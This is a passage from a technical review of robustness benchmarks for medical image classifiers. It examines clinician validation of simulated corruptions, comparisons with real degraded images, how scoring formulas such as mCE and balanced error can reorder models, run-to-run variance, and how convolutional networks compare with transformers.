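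Using the same three originals 45 times also makes recognition easier, because an expert who has identified a cell at level 1 already knows the answer at level 5. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether one person saw all the versions, how many experts took part, or what the experts knew about the corruptions. A fair test would show each expert only one version of each original.

Three original images are also too few to cover the six cervical classes, and one unusually clear or difficult image would affect a third of the results. We can learn something about the nine corruptions from the 135 images, but little about how those corruptions affect the variety of tissue in the full dataset.

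### The radiologists' review of MedQ-Deg

The review by Liu and colleagues was far larger. The three radiologists independently went through all the degraded image-question pairs in random order and chose to keep or discard each one. The paper gives these grounds for discarding a pair:

| Ground for discarding | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The degradation has no practical occurrence or clinical significance in that modality | Occurrence |
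| The degradation destroys the features needed to answer the question | Diagnosis |
| The L2 image, the most degraded version, has no discernible diagnostic content | Diagnosis |
| The L2 image looks the same as the clean one | Severity |
| The severity level or the type of degradation is wrong | Labelling |
| The clean image is already of poor quality | Original image |
| The image does not belong to any of the seven modalities | Original image |
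| The question has no visual connection to the image, or the text alone gives away the answer | Question |

The 8.3% covers all of these grounds together, and Liu and colleagues give no breakdown, so it isn't an estimate of how many degradations were unrealistic. The radiologists may have discarded most of these pairs because of bad questions or poor original images.

The paper's main text and appendix also state the rule about lost diagnoses differently. The appendix requires a degraded image to keep some diagnostic content, while the main text requires it to keep the feature needed to answer the question. If a degraded CT slice still shows the liver clearly but no longer shows a small lesion, pairing it with a question about the lesion would pass the appendix's rule but fail the main text's. The stricter rule is better for a benchmark, but it isn't clear which one the radiologists applied.

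Liu and colleagues do not report how often the radiologists agreed or how they settled disagreements, and the rule they used could make a large difference. If each radiologist independently rejected 5% of the pairs, removing every pair with at least one rejection would remove about 14% of them, while requiring a majority would remove less than 1%. Real decisions would overlap more, but without knowing the rule, we cannot tell whether 8.3% reflects broad agreement or one strict radiologist.

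Reviewing the 20,588 degraded pairs in the finished benchmark would also have taken each radiologist at least 57 hours, at ten seconds per pair. A radiologist can notice in ten seconds that noise has ruined an image, but may need longer to decide whether a subtle fracture is still visible.

Liu and colleagues still include at least one questionable degradation. They list rotation as a general degradation for all seven modalities. A rotated brain scan can imitate a badly positioned patient, but a pathology slide has no correct orientation, so rotating it doesn't create a fault.

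Neither this review nor the one by Zhang and colleagues included a blinded comparison with real faults. In such a comparison, clinicians would try to tell real examples from simulated ones. If they were right only about half the time, the simulation would at least be visually convincing.

Visual similarity is an imperfect test of whether a corruption suits a benchmark, though. A radiologist may overlook a difference in noise grain that affects a network, while a pathologist may immediately spot a crude simulated pen mark that hides the tissue as effectively as a real one. The comparison would be most useful for faults whose shape matters, such as tissue folds or CT streaks.

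### Benchmarks with other kinds of support

Di Salvo and colleagues call the MedMNIST-C corruptions realistic in their paper's title, but they report no clinician review. Their literature search supports that these faults occur, but not that the simulated faults look like real ones or that the images remain readable at severity level 5.

*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* has unusually reliable labels, because a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis of all 194 melanomas and 125 nevi. But a biopsy does not show whether a dermatologist could recognise the lesion in a photograph, and some melanomas look harmless even in a sharp image. To find out how much diagnostic information a corruption removes, researchers would first need to know dermatologists' accuracy on the 319 clean images.

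This kind of study would be fairly easy to score under the benchmark's rules, because the researchers keep the labels private and assess the results that other groups send them. A dermatology department could, in principle, submit its own readings of the corrupted images and receive a score on the same terms as a network.

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, define severity in clinical terms. A "weak" artefact partly obscures the image but leaves it interpretable, while a "strong" one makes it ungradable, meaning nobody can reliably classify it as normal or diseased. They tested models that take both images and text, using 200 images each from brain MRI, chest X-ray and retinal OCT. The five simulated artefacts were noise, motion, cropping, rotation and bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the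 image.

However, Cheng and colleagues produced both versions with preset parameters, and the article doesn't mention any clinicians reading the images. They list the preset levels as a limitation and call for measured thresholds. Until someone checks the images, "interpretable" and "ungradable" describe only what the researchers expect a doctor could do with them.

Rotation is the clearest problem. Cheng and colleagues count strongly rotated images as ungradable, but they also write that rotation only alters an image's orientation, and a radiologist can turn the image back. If a model answers the medical question instead of reporting poor image quality, the benchmark records a missed artefact, even though a radiologist might see nothing wrong with the response.

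### Common faults that are missing from the lists

Clinicians can only review the corruptions that researchers show them, so a review won't reveal which ones are missing. *OASIS* (Sizikova, 2026) provides an independent list for skin images, with software that simulates five common artefacts: calibration charts, rulers, dark frames, hair and blood vessels. Of these, the MedMNIST-C list for dermoscopy includes only dark frames, as black corners, although it also has four types of noise.

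Hair is probably realistic in all three senses. It is common, software can draw it convincingly, and a dermatologist can usually judge a lesion with a few hairs across it. Even extensive testing with noise is unlikely to reveal whether a network mistakes a hair for part of the lesion's border.

A ruler in a photograph can mislead a network even if it hides little of the lesion. Doctors may be more likely to measure lesions that worry them, in which case rulers will appear more often beside melanomas in the training images. The network can then learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Adding a ruler to a photograph of a harmless mole would test whether it has done so.

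Blood vessels are harder to use in a benchmark because dermatologists also look at vessel patterns to make a diagnosis. Adding vessels could change the correct diagnosis, so a dermatologist would have to check the altered images.

Sizikova's list has a different purpose from a corruption benchmark. OASIS produces matched images with and without an artefact, which developers can use to train image-editing models. Its five artefacts are objects and structures in the picture, so the absence of blur doesn't show that blur is rare.

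### When doctors and networks read the same images

Reader studies, in which doctors and networks diagnose the same degraded images, provide the most useful evidence about whether a corruption is fair. If both fail, the corruption has probably removed information needed for the diagnosis, but if only the network fails, the failure is hard to blame on image quality.

The recognition test by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this. Their experts failed on 13% of the corrupted lymph node images, while the networks misclassified 23% to 29%. For the corrupted cervical images, the experts failed on 6% and the networks misclassified 26% to 33%. The experts seem to have coped better, especially with the cervical cells, but they read versions of only three originals per dataset, while the networks classified tens of thousands of images. If the researchers chose clear examples for the review, the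 experts had a much easier test.

In 2022, Makino and colleagues compared how radiologists and networks read mammograms after a filter had removed fine detail. For soft-tissue lesions, they found that the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists ignored. For microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium, the comparison was inconclusive. A radiologist may therefore be able to read an image that has lost the features a network was using. Such an image is still a fair test, and the network's failure on it is a warning about what the network has learned.

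A reader study would have to test only a selection of a benchmark's corruptions and severity levels. If dermatologists classify about 85% of the images correctly, estimating their accuracy to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 readings for each combination of corruption and severity level. MedMNIST-C has 75 such combinations for dermoscopy, so testing them all would take about 15,000 readings.

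Testing four corruptions at three severity levels would need only 2,400 images. Eight dermatologists could review 300 each, which would take each of them two and a half hours at 30 seconds per image. The study should also include clean images, since the dermatologists' error rate on them is the baseline for measuring any decline. A study of this size wouldn't settle how the corruptions affect diagnosis of rare diseases.

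### Checks against real images

Some researchers have compared their benchmarks with real images instead of asking clinicians. Zhang and colleagues found that error on clean validation images predicted error on the separate test set poorly, then checked whether error on corrupted validation images predicted it better. The table gives the correlation with test error, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

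| | Error on clean validation images | Error on corrupted validation images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT | −0.02 | 0.45 |

The paper's introduction wrongly attaches the LocalTCT figures to PatchCamelyon. The results section has them as above.

Corrupted images give higher correlations than clean ones on both datasets, but the evidence is weak because each correlation comes from only 30 points. If these points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for PatchCamelyon would be about 0.01 to 0.64 with clean images and 0.18 to 0.74 with corrupted ones, so the difference between correlations of 0.37 and 0.51 could easily be chance. The improvement for LocalTCT is larger, but its intervals also overlap, at −0.38 to 0.34 with clean images and 0.11 to 0.70 with corrupted ones.

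The true uncertainty is probably greater. Zhang and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from three random starting points each, which presumably accounts for the 30 data points. Three runs of the same network tend to behave alike, so they provide less information than three different networks.

Error on corrupted images can also correlate with test error without the corruptions resembling real faults. A network that depends heavily on exact colours will do badly both when software changes the hue and when another laboratory stains its slides differently. The hue change can therefore predict the failure even if it doesn't look much like the difference in staining. Such a corruption may still be good enough for choosing between networks.

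A control with unrealistic corruptions would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could add snow to the pathology images at a strength that causes about the same average error as the pathology faults. If snow predicted the test error equally well, the choice of pathology faults would have contributed little to the result.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on retinal photographs with real faults. They selected 100 high-quality photographs, 100 low-quality but interpretable ones and 100 ungradable ones from a collection that covers 147 hospitals in China. Ophthalmologists had graded diabetic eye disease in the collection and marked the images they could not grade. Most models were less accurate on the low-quality photographs than on the high-quality ones, as they had been with simulated artefacts.

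These photographs contain several faults at once, which is an advantage over the simulations. But the study simulated artefacts only on brain MRI, chest X-rays and OCT scans, so it can't show whether simulated blur on a retinal photograph has the same effect as real blur. The good and bad photographs may also come from different patients, so some of the loss of accuracy could reflect harder cases.

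Liu and colleagues made two comparisons with 2,000 real degraded images, whose source they do not give. In one, they used BiomedCLIP, a network trained to match biomedical images with their captions, to turn each real image and each of 2,000 simulated ones into a list of numbers. They then plotted the images with t-SNE, which places images with similar numbers close together on a flat map. Real and simulated images overlapped within each modality, and they concluded that the simulations capture characteristics similar to those of the real images.

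This is weak evidence. Captions usually describe the organ and the disease, so training a network on them does little to make it encode the exact texture of the noise. The comparison also doesn't include clean images, which might well fall in the same areas of the map. In that case, the overlap would only show that degraded chest X-rays still resemble other chest X-rays.

The map also discards much of the information, because t-SNE reduces hundreds of numbers to two and is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together. Two groups can differ consistently in a few of the original numbers and still look mixed on the map. Plotting several modalities together makes this worse, because CT and endoscopy images differ from each other far more than real and simulated blur do.

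A stronger test would be to train a simple classifier to separate real from simulated degradation using all the original features. If it did no better than chance, the two groups would at least be hard to distinguish in those features. The researchers would first have to match the two groups on hospital, disease and original image quality, because the classifier could otherwise separate them by where the images came from.

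For the other comparison, Liu and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on mild and severe degradations, both real and simulated. Only a few neighbouring models swapped places between rankings. They concluded that scores on simulated images are reliable proxies for real-world rankings.

The ranking may carry over, but general ability could explain most of this. The 40 models in MedQ-Deg range from 43% to 74% accuracy on clean images, a spread of 31 percentage points, while severe degradation lowers their accuracy by only 3 to 9 points. A strong model can therefore lose much more accuracy than a weak one and still score far higher. Across all 40 models, the correlation between accuracy on clean images and accuracy at L2 works out at 0.98, so ranking the models on clean images alone would probably have done nearly as well.

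| Model | Clean | L2 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med (14B) | 70.0% | 65.4% | 4.6 |
| Lingshu (7B) | 69.7% | 61.3% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 46.8% | 42.8% | 4.0 |

DeepSeek-VL2 loses the least of these three but remains far behind the others. Hulu-Med and Lingshu are almost level on clean images, so the gap of about four points between them at L2 is mostly due to robustness. Comparing pairs like this on real degraded images would test the simulations much better than comparing the whole ranking. If Lingshu did not fall behind Hulu-Med on those images, the simulated difference would be misleading, even if both models stayed well above DeepSeek-VL2.

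Repeat examinations would allow an even more direct check. When a radiographer takes a second X-ray because the first was blurred, the hospital has a bad image and a good one of the same patient, taken minutes apart. Researchers could blur the good image to the same degree and compare a model's predictions on the two blurred images. Repeated photographs of skin lesions, like those Young and colleagues used, could serve the same purpose if some are clearly worse than others.

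## How are the scores calculated, and can the formula change the ranking?

The formula can change the ranking. Some scores measure how often a model is wrong on corrupted images, and others measure how much worse it does on corrupted images than on clean ones. A model can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other, and medical benchmarks use both.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of model $f$ on images with corruption $c$ at severity level $s$, and let $E_{\text{clean}}^f$ be its clean error. In symbols, Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption error (CE) for one corruption, and its mean over all 15 (mCE), are

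$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f.$$

Papers usually print these as percentages.

Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severity levels, is 92.3% for impulse noise and 56.5% for brightness, so one extra percentage point of error adds 1.1 to a model's score for impulse noise and 1.8 to its score for brightness.

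The relative version, on which ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet, subtracts the clean errors first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

This makes the weights much less even. Impulse noise raises AlexNet's error by 48.8 points and brightness raises it by only 13.0, so one extra point of error now adds 2.0 to the impulse noise score and 7.7 to the brightness score.

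A small divisor can also inflate a single result. JPEG compression adds 17.2 points to AlexNet's error and about 39 to the error of SqueezeNet, a small network, so SqueezeNet's relative error on JPEG is 229. SqueezeNet's mean relative error over all 15 corruptions is 118, but it would be about 110 without JPEG.

### Why MedMNIST-C uses balanced error

Di Salvo and colleagues keep both formulas but replace the ordinary error rate with balanced error, as *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* had done before them. If a model correctly classifies a share $a_k$ of the images in class $k$, and there are $K$ classes, its balanced error is

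$$B=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k.$$

They made this change because many of their datasets have far more images of some classes than of others. Suppose a test set has 900 images of harmless moles and 100 of melanomas. On clean images, a network correctly classifies 95% of the harmless moles and 65% of the melanomas. On badly blurred images, it classifies every image as a harmless mole.

| | Clean | Blurred |
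|---|---|---|
| Moles classified correctly | 95% | 100% |
| Melanomas classified correctly | 65% | 0% |
| Ordinary error | 8% | 10% |
| Balanced error | 20% | 50% |

The ordinary error rises by only two points, although the network now misses every melanoma.

MedMNIST-C's two scores for a corruption are

$$\mathrm{BE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}B_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}B_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{rBE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(B_{s,c}^f-B_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(B_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-B_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

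The symbols mean the same as before, with $B$ in place of $E$. For each dataset, Di Salvo and colleagues average the scores over that dataset's own list of corruptions. The larger chest X-ray dataset allows several findings per image, so they also average over the findings for that dataset.

Balanced error can change a lot with a single prediction when a class is small. If the test set above had only ten melanomas, a changed prediction on one of them would move the balanced error by five points. Balanced error also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. The retinal dataset grades disease in five steps, but Di Salvo and colleagues treat the grades as unordered classes, so mistaking the most severe grade for a healthy eye counts the same as being one grade off.

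### Dividing by the model's own clean error

Zhang and colleagues compare each network with itself instead of with AlexNet. They divide its average error on corrupted images by its clean error:

$$R_c^f=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{E_{\text{clean}}^f}.$$

For OmniCE, Huang and colleagues report the ratio of a network's error on corrupted images to its error on clean ones, alongside an error divided by AlexNet's. A ratio of 2 means the network makes twice as many errors on corrupted images as on clean ones. They abbreviate this ratio as rCE, which is easy to confuse with ImageNet-C's relative corruption error. Di Salvo and colleagues seem to confuse the two, since they write that Huang and colleagues adopted the ImageNet-C measure.

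Another option is to divide scores instead of errors. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) reports "retention", which is a model's score on corrupted images divided by its score on clean images.

### One example with two winners

Suppose that corruption raises AlexNet's error from 20% to 40%, model A's from 10% to 30%, and model B's from 25% to 35%.

| | AlexNet | Model A | Model B | Better of A and B |
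|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20% | 10% | 25% | A |
| Error on corrupted images | 40% | 30% | 35% | A |
| Corrupted error divided by AlexNet's | 100 | 75 | 87.5 | A |
| Added error divided by AlexNet's | 100 | 100 | 50 | B |
| Corrupted error divided by own clean error | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | B |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 75% | 78% | 87% | B |

The second and third rows show which model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. The last three show which model's performance drops less under corruption, measured by the increase in errors, the ratio of errors on corrupted images to errors on clean ones, or the share of correct answers the model keeps.

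A hospital choosing between these models should take A. If a share $q$ of its images is corrupted like those in the test, the overall error is $10+20q$ percent for model A and $25+10q$ percent for model B, so A has the lower error even if every image is corrupted. Model B's smaller increase in error would matter only if the hospital's images were worse than those in the test, because A's error might then exceed B's.

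The relative scores are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change in training has made a network less sensitive to blur, but they can rank networks differently. AlexNet and model A both lose 20 points, so they tie on relative error. AlexNet made more errors on clean images, which gives it the better ratio, at 2.0 against 3.0, but the worse retention, at 75% against 78%.

Imam and colleagues also divide the clean error by a baseline model's clean error, so that readers can compare a model's clean and corrupted scores. This comparison can be badly misleading. With AlexNet as the baseline, model B scores 125 on clean images (25 divided by 20, as a percentage) and 87.5 on corrupted ones, so it seems to do better on corrupted images even though its error is ten points higher.

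### The same effect in published results

Zhang and colleagues' results on lymph node images (PatchCamelyon) show how much the ratio depends on clean error. Of the networks they tested, AlexNet has the highest clean error but the best ratio, while MobileNetV2 has the lowest clean error but the worst ratio. Multiplying a network's clean error by its ratio gives its approximate error on corrupted images.

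| | Clean error | Ratio | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.94% | 1.80 | about 26.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68% | 2.75 | about 26.6% |

AlexNet's better ratio isn't a reason to prefer it to MobileNetV2. The two networks have nearly the same error rate on corrupted images, and AlexNet makes about five more errors per hundred clean images. The ratio does reflect a real difference, since corruption adds about 17 percentage points to MobileNetV2's error rate and about 12 to AlexNet's.

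Huang and colleagues' results include a more extreme case. On their lymph node images, AlexNet has a clean error of 12.9%, and VGG16, a somewhat newer network, has 4.2%. When the slides have too little of both stains, these errors rise to about 30% and 16.5%. VGG16 still makes little more than half as many errors as AlexNet, but its ratio of corrupted to clean error is higher, at 3.9 compared with 2.3.

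Retention can favour weak models for the same reason. A network that gave every image the same answer would retain 100% of its clean score. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four small networks on seven MedMNIST datasets, with only 50 images per class, and tested them on five corruptions at three severity levels. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each class and averages over the classes. A network called ABMIL had the highest average retention, at 0.96, but came third of the four on corrupted images. On the pathology dataset, ABMIL kept 98% of its clean score of 0.257, while another network, TransMIL, kept 96% of its clean score of 0.523, so TransMIL scored nearly twice as high on corrupted images.

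To compare networks overall, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero rank them on each dataset and average the ranks. This avoids division but ignores the size of each difference. Their own network, ZACH-ViT, has the best average rank on corrupted images, at 1.57 against TransMIL's 2.00. Its lead of 0.775 to 0.774 on the pneumonia dataset counts as much as TransMIL's lead of 0.501 to 0.443 on pathology. If the pneumonia result had gone the other way, the average ranks would have been 1.71 for ZACH-ViT and 1.86 for TransMIL.

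### Averaging before or after dividing

In MedMNIST-C, the ranking changes depending on whether losses are averaged before or after dividing by AlexNet's. The table gives Di Salvo and colleagues' results averaged over all 12 datasets. The fourth column is each network's average loss divided by AlexNet's, and the last column is the published relative balanced error.

| | Clean balanced accuracy | Corrupted balanced accuracy | Points lost | Loss divided by AlexNet's | Published rBE |
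|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 44 | 59.9 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 92 | 114.0 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 122 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 129 | 148.4 |

VGG16 loses fewer points than AlexNet on average, but its published relative error is 14% worse. The two measures also rank ResNet50 and DenseNet121 in opposite orders. This happens because the published score is calculated by dividing separately for each corruption and dataset, then averaging the ratios.

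Suppose JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's performance by 2 points and VGG16's by 4, while noise lowers AlexNet's by 30 points and VGG16's by 24.

| | JPEG | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's loss | 2 | 30 | 16 |
| VGG16's loss | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| VGG16's loss divided by AlexNet's | 200 | 80 | 140 |

VGG16 loses less on average, 14 points against 16, which is a ratio of 87.5%. But the average of the two ratios is 140%, because the 2-point difference on JPEG outweighs the 6-point difference on noise. The real results may well have a similar cause, since VGG16's normalised balanced error is 128 for the digital corruptions (JPEG and pixelation) but between 80 and 91 for every other category.

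Di Salvo and colleagues write that VGG16 shows a severe performance drop, citing its relative error. The raw figures support only a narrower claim, that VGG16 does worse than AlexNet on some corruptions that hardly affect AlexNet. On the average image, VGG16's performance drops slightly less than AlexNet's.

Averaging errors across corruptions before dividing by AlexNet's lets the most damaging corruptions dominate the score. Dividing first can let the most harmless ones dominate, especially in the relative version, where the divisor can approach zero, or even become negative if a mild corruption happens to help AlexNet. If AlexNet gained one point of accuracy and another network lost one, that network's relative error would be −100, which would improve its average.

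### Choosing the reference model

The choice of baseline can change the ranking, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that any baseline will do is true only in the sense that any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale. Suppose model C has an error of 40% on noise and 30% on blur, and model D has 56% and 20%. With a baseline that has errors of 80% and 40%, C scores 62.5 and D scores 60, so D is ahead. With a baseline that has 50% on both, C scores 70 and D scores 76, so C is ahead.

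Scores with different references are also hard to compare. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a general benchmark for vision-language models, uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset as the reference. The best models on two of its datasets score 62.9 and 85.0, and the reference models' clean error rates on those datasets are 14.7% and 68.8%. If corruption added no errors for the reference models, these scores would correspond to error rates of about 9% and 58%, which are much further apart than the scores.

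The AlexNet errors used to normalise scores may differ between papers. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) note that researchers have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways, and they take both their data format and AlexNet's errors from one earlier paper. They also report the plain average error alongside the normalised one, so readers can compare models without using the AlexNet baseline. For MedMNIST-C, Di Salvo and colleagues include fixed baseline values in their software package, so users do not have to train their own AlexNet.

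### Does confidence fall as the image gets worse?

A network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction, should fall as the image gets worse. Zhang and colleagues' third score, the corruption error of confidence, counts how often this does not happen.

Let $p_0$ be the network's confidence on the clean image and $p_1$ to $p_5$ its confidence at the five severity levels. For one image and one corruption, the score is

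$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{0\le s<t\le 5}\mathbf{1}[p_t\ge p_s],$$

where $s$ and $t$ are two levels, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Averaging over all images gives the network's score.

Suppose the six confidences at levels 0 to 5 are 0.95, 0.90, 0.93, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.75. Confidence rises from level 1 to level 2 and from level 4 to level 5, and it falls with severity in every other pair of levels. Six values make 15 pairs, so the score is 2/15, or 0.13. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula divides by 10, the number of pairs among five values, which would give 0.20. Anyone comparing new results with theirs should check which divisor the code uses.

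The score depends only on the order of the network's confidence values across the corruption levels. A network whose confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.98 over five levels gets a perfect score, even if all of its predictions are wrong. The score does not measure whether a confidence of 0.9 means that the network is right 90% of the time. It also assumes that every level is harder than the one before. Mild brightening can break this assumption, and a network that became more confident would lose points for a reasonable response.

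### How much do scores vary between training runs?

Training a network involves chance, such as in its random starting weights and the order of the training images, so running the same program with different random seeds produces slightly different networks. These networks may perform almost identically on clean images but can perform very differently on corrupted ones.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated images at level 5, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. For brightness at level 5, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Clean accuracy did not reliably identify the copies that did best on corrupted images.

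The same work found a similar pattern in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that its smaller size did not explain the whole difference.

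With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, two equally good networks trained once each would differ by more than 3.4 points about a third of the time. If each network's score were averaged over three runs, they would differ by more than about 2 points equally often. Pixelation at level 5 is an extreme case, and an average over many corruptions should vary less.

Di Salvo and colleagues average three runs, but their results table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The 1.2-point difference between the losses of AlexNet and VGG16 could therefore be due to chance, and if so, neither order of averaging gives a meaningful ranking of the two.

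Collecting more test images does not remove the uncertainty caused by variation between runs. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between medical imaging models whose scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A lead of about one point was very likely to be false, however large the test set, and a convincing lead had to exceed three points. The one-point standard deviation came from studies with at most a few hundred test images, so the simulations may overstate the problem for larger datasets.

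### What to publish

For each training run, a paper should give the clean error and the raw error for every corruption at every severity level. For dermoscopy in MedMNIST-C, this means 76 numbers per run, which fit easily in a supplementary file. Readers can calculate any of the error-based scores above from these numbers, but they can't recover the raw errors from an average of ratios.

The paper should also state whether the errors are balanced, which reference model it uses, what that model's raw errors are, and whether it averages before or after dividing by them. If rare diseases matter, it should also report accuracy for each class.

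To measure how much a ratio varies between runs, researchers should calculate it for each run and then take the standard deviation of those ratios. The separate spreads of clean and corrupted error are not enough, because they don't show whether runs with low clean error also tend to have low corrupted error. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it is better to list all three results than to report a standard deviation alone.

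## How well do classifiers and segmentation models hold up?

On average, classifiers make about 1.3 to over 4 times as many errors on corrupted medical images as on clean ones. Segmentation models vary even more. Some perform almost as well on corrupted images, while one brain tumour model that is nearly perfect on clean scans fails almost completely under heavy noise.

### How much accuracy do classifiers lose?

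The tests cover two main kinds of classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with all the others.

The dermoscopy study *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* tested four convolutional networks. All four were susceptible to the corruptions in SAM-C and to the slight image changes in SAM-P, a companion dataset for testing whether predictions stay the same. Because the labels are private, nobody else can calculate other scores, such as accuracy on melanomas alone.

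Later benchmarks give more detail. The table shows the range across networks, with errors on corrupted images averaged over corruptions and severity levels.

| Test | Networks | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node, Zhang and colleagues | 10 convolutional | 9.7–14.9% | 23.2–28.8% |
| Cervical cells, Zhang and colleagues | 10 convolutional, 3 transformers | 12.6–16.1% | 26.4–32.9% |
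| MedMNIST-C, Di Salvo and colleagues (balanced error, 12 datasets) | 4 convolutional, 1 transformer | 19.5–24.6% | 28.0–43.8% |
| Colon tissue, Huang and colleagues | DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 5.0% | about 24% |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, corruption causes the average network to make about 14 more errors per hundred lymph node images and 16 more per hundred cervical images. The rows don't rank modalities, because each benchmark uses its own corruptions and corruption strengths.

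Nearly all of these networks date from before 2022, and the tests from 2026 still use old or very small ones. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two convolutional designs from 2015, on colon tissue images from MedMNIST. It measured the probability that a network still classifies an image correctly after a random corruption within set limits. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but this probability was 77% for changes in saturation, 66% for defocus blur and 40% for motion blur. These designs are therefore still vulnerable to corruption, but the result is weak evidence about the large pretrained image models that a hospital might buy today.

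### Which corruptions do the most damage?

In pathology, corruptions that change the whole image reduce accuracy far more than objects lying on the slide do. Huang and colleagues' results for DenseNet121 on colon tissue are typical, although the exact order of the corruptions differs between networks. The last column is the ratio multiplied by the network's 5.0% error on clean images.

| Corruption | Error divided by clean error | Approximate error |
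|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 13.5 | 68% |
| Cold colour | 10.6 | 53% |
| Warm colour | 10.5 | 53% |
| Defocus | 7.6 | 38% |
| Too much eosin | 6.9 | 35% |
| Too little hematoxylin | 6.8 | 34% |
| Underexposure | 3.2 | 16% |
| Crack | 1.4 | 7% |
| Bubble | 1.2 | 6% |
| Stain deposit | 1.1 | 6% |
| Knife line | 1.0 | 5% |

A bubble leaves part of the patch untouched, often with enough tissue to identify the tissue type, but a colour cast changes every pixel. Huang and colleagues suggest that colour casts do the most harm to networks that closely fit the colours of the original images, such as DenseNet121.

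The experiment may exaggerate the effect of colour. The lymph node images all had the same staining style, so the networks didn't see differences that could have helped them learn to ignore colour. A network trained on slides from many laboratories might cope better with a warmer lamp.

Zhang and colleagues also found that objects on the slide did little harm. Most of their networks had an error below 20% when a pen mark crossed the image, but above 30% under defocus blur. AlexNet's error was 21% under JPEG compression and 38.5% when the hue changed. They suggest that AlexNet relies more on overall colour statistics than on fine texture, so losing texture has little effect on it.

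Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao conclude that blur is substantially harder for their networks than changes in colour or appearance, but their results support this for motion blur and not for defocus blur. The two networks had a 66% and 72% chance of a correct answer under defocus, slightly better than the 63% and 68% under brightening.

MedMNIST-C covers many more modalities, but its published category scores divide each network's error by AlexNet's, so they can't be used to tell which category is worst. ResNet50 scores 177 on digital corruptions, which is much worse than AlexNet, and 95 on task-specific ones such as bubbles and black corners, which is slightly better. If AlexNet's own error on the task-specific corruptions was very high, a score of 95 would still be a poor result.

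Even on Di Salvo and colleagues' own scale, task-specific corruptions affect the vision transformer more than noise does, with scores of 71 and 50. The researchers nevertheless write that task-specific corruptions have the least impact of any type on the transformer, ResNet50 and DenseNet121.

### Do vision transformers hold up better?

In MedMNIST-C, the transformer ViT-B/16 loses less than half as much balanced accuracy as any of the four convolutional networks. It also has the lowest error of the five networks in every category of corruption, and its lead is largest for noise.

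The advantage is much smaller in the cervical cell test by Zhang and colleagues:

| | Mean clean error | Mean error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Three transformers | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| Ten convolutional networks | 13.5% | 30.1% |

On average, the transformers do slightly worse than the convolutional networks on clean images and slightly better on corrupted ones. But EfficientNetB7, a convolutional network, has the lowest error on corrupted images, at 26.4%. The best transformer, DeiT, has 27.8%, and the plain ViT has 30.9%, which is worse than the average convolutional network.

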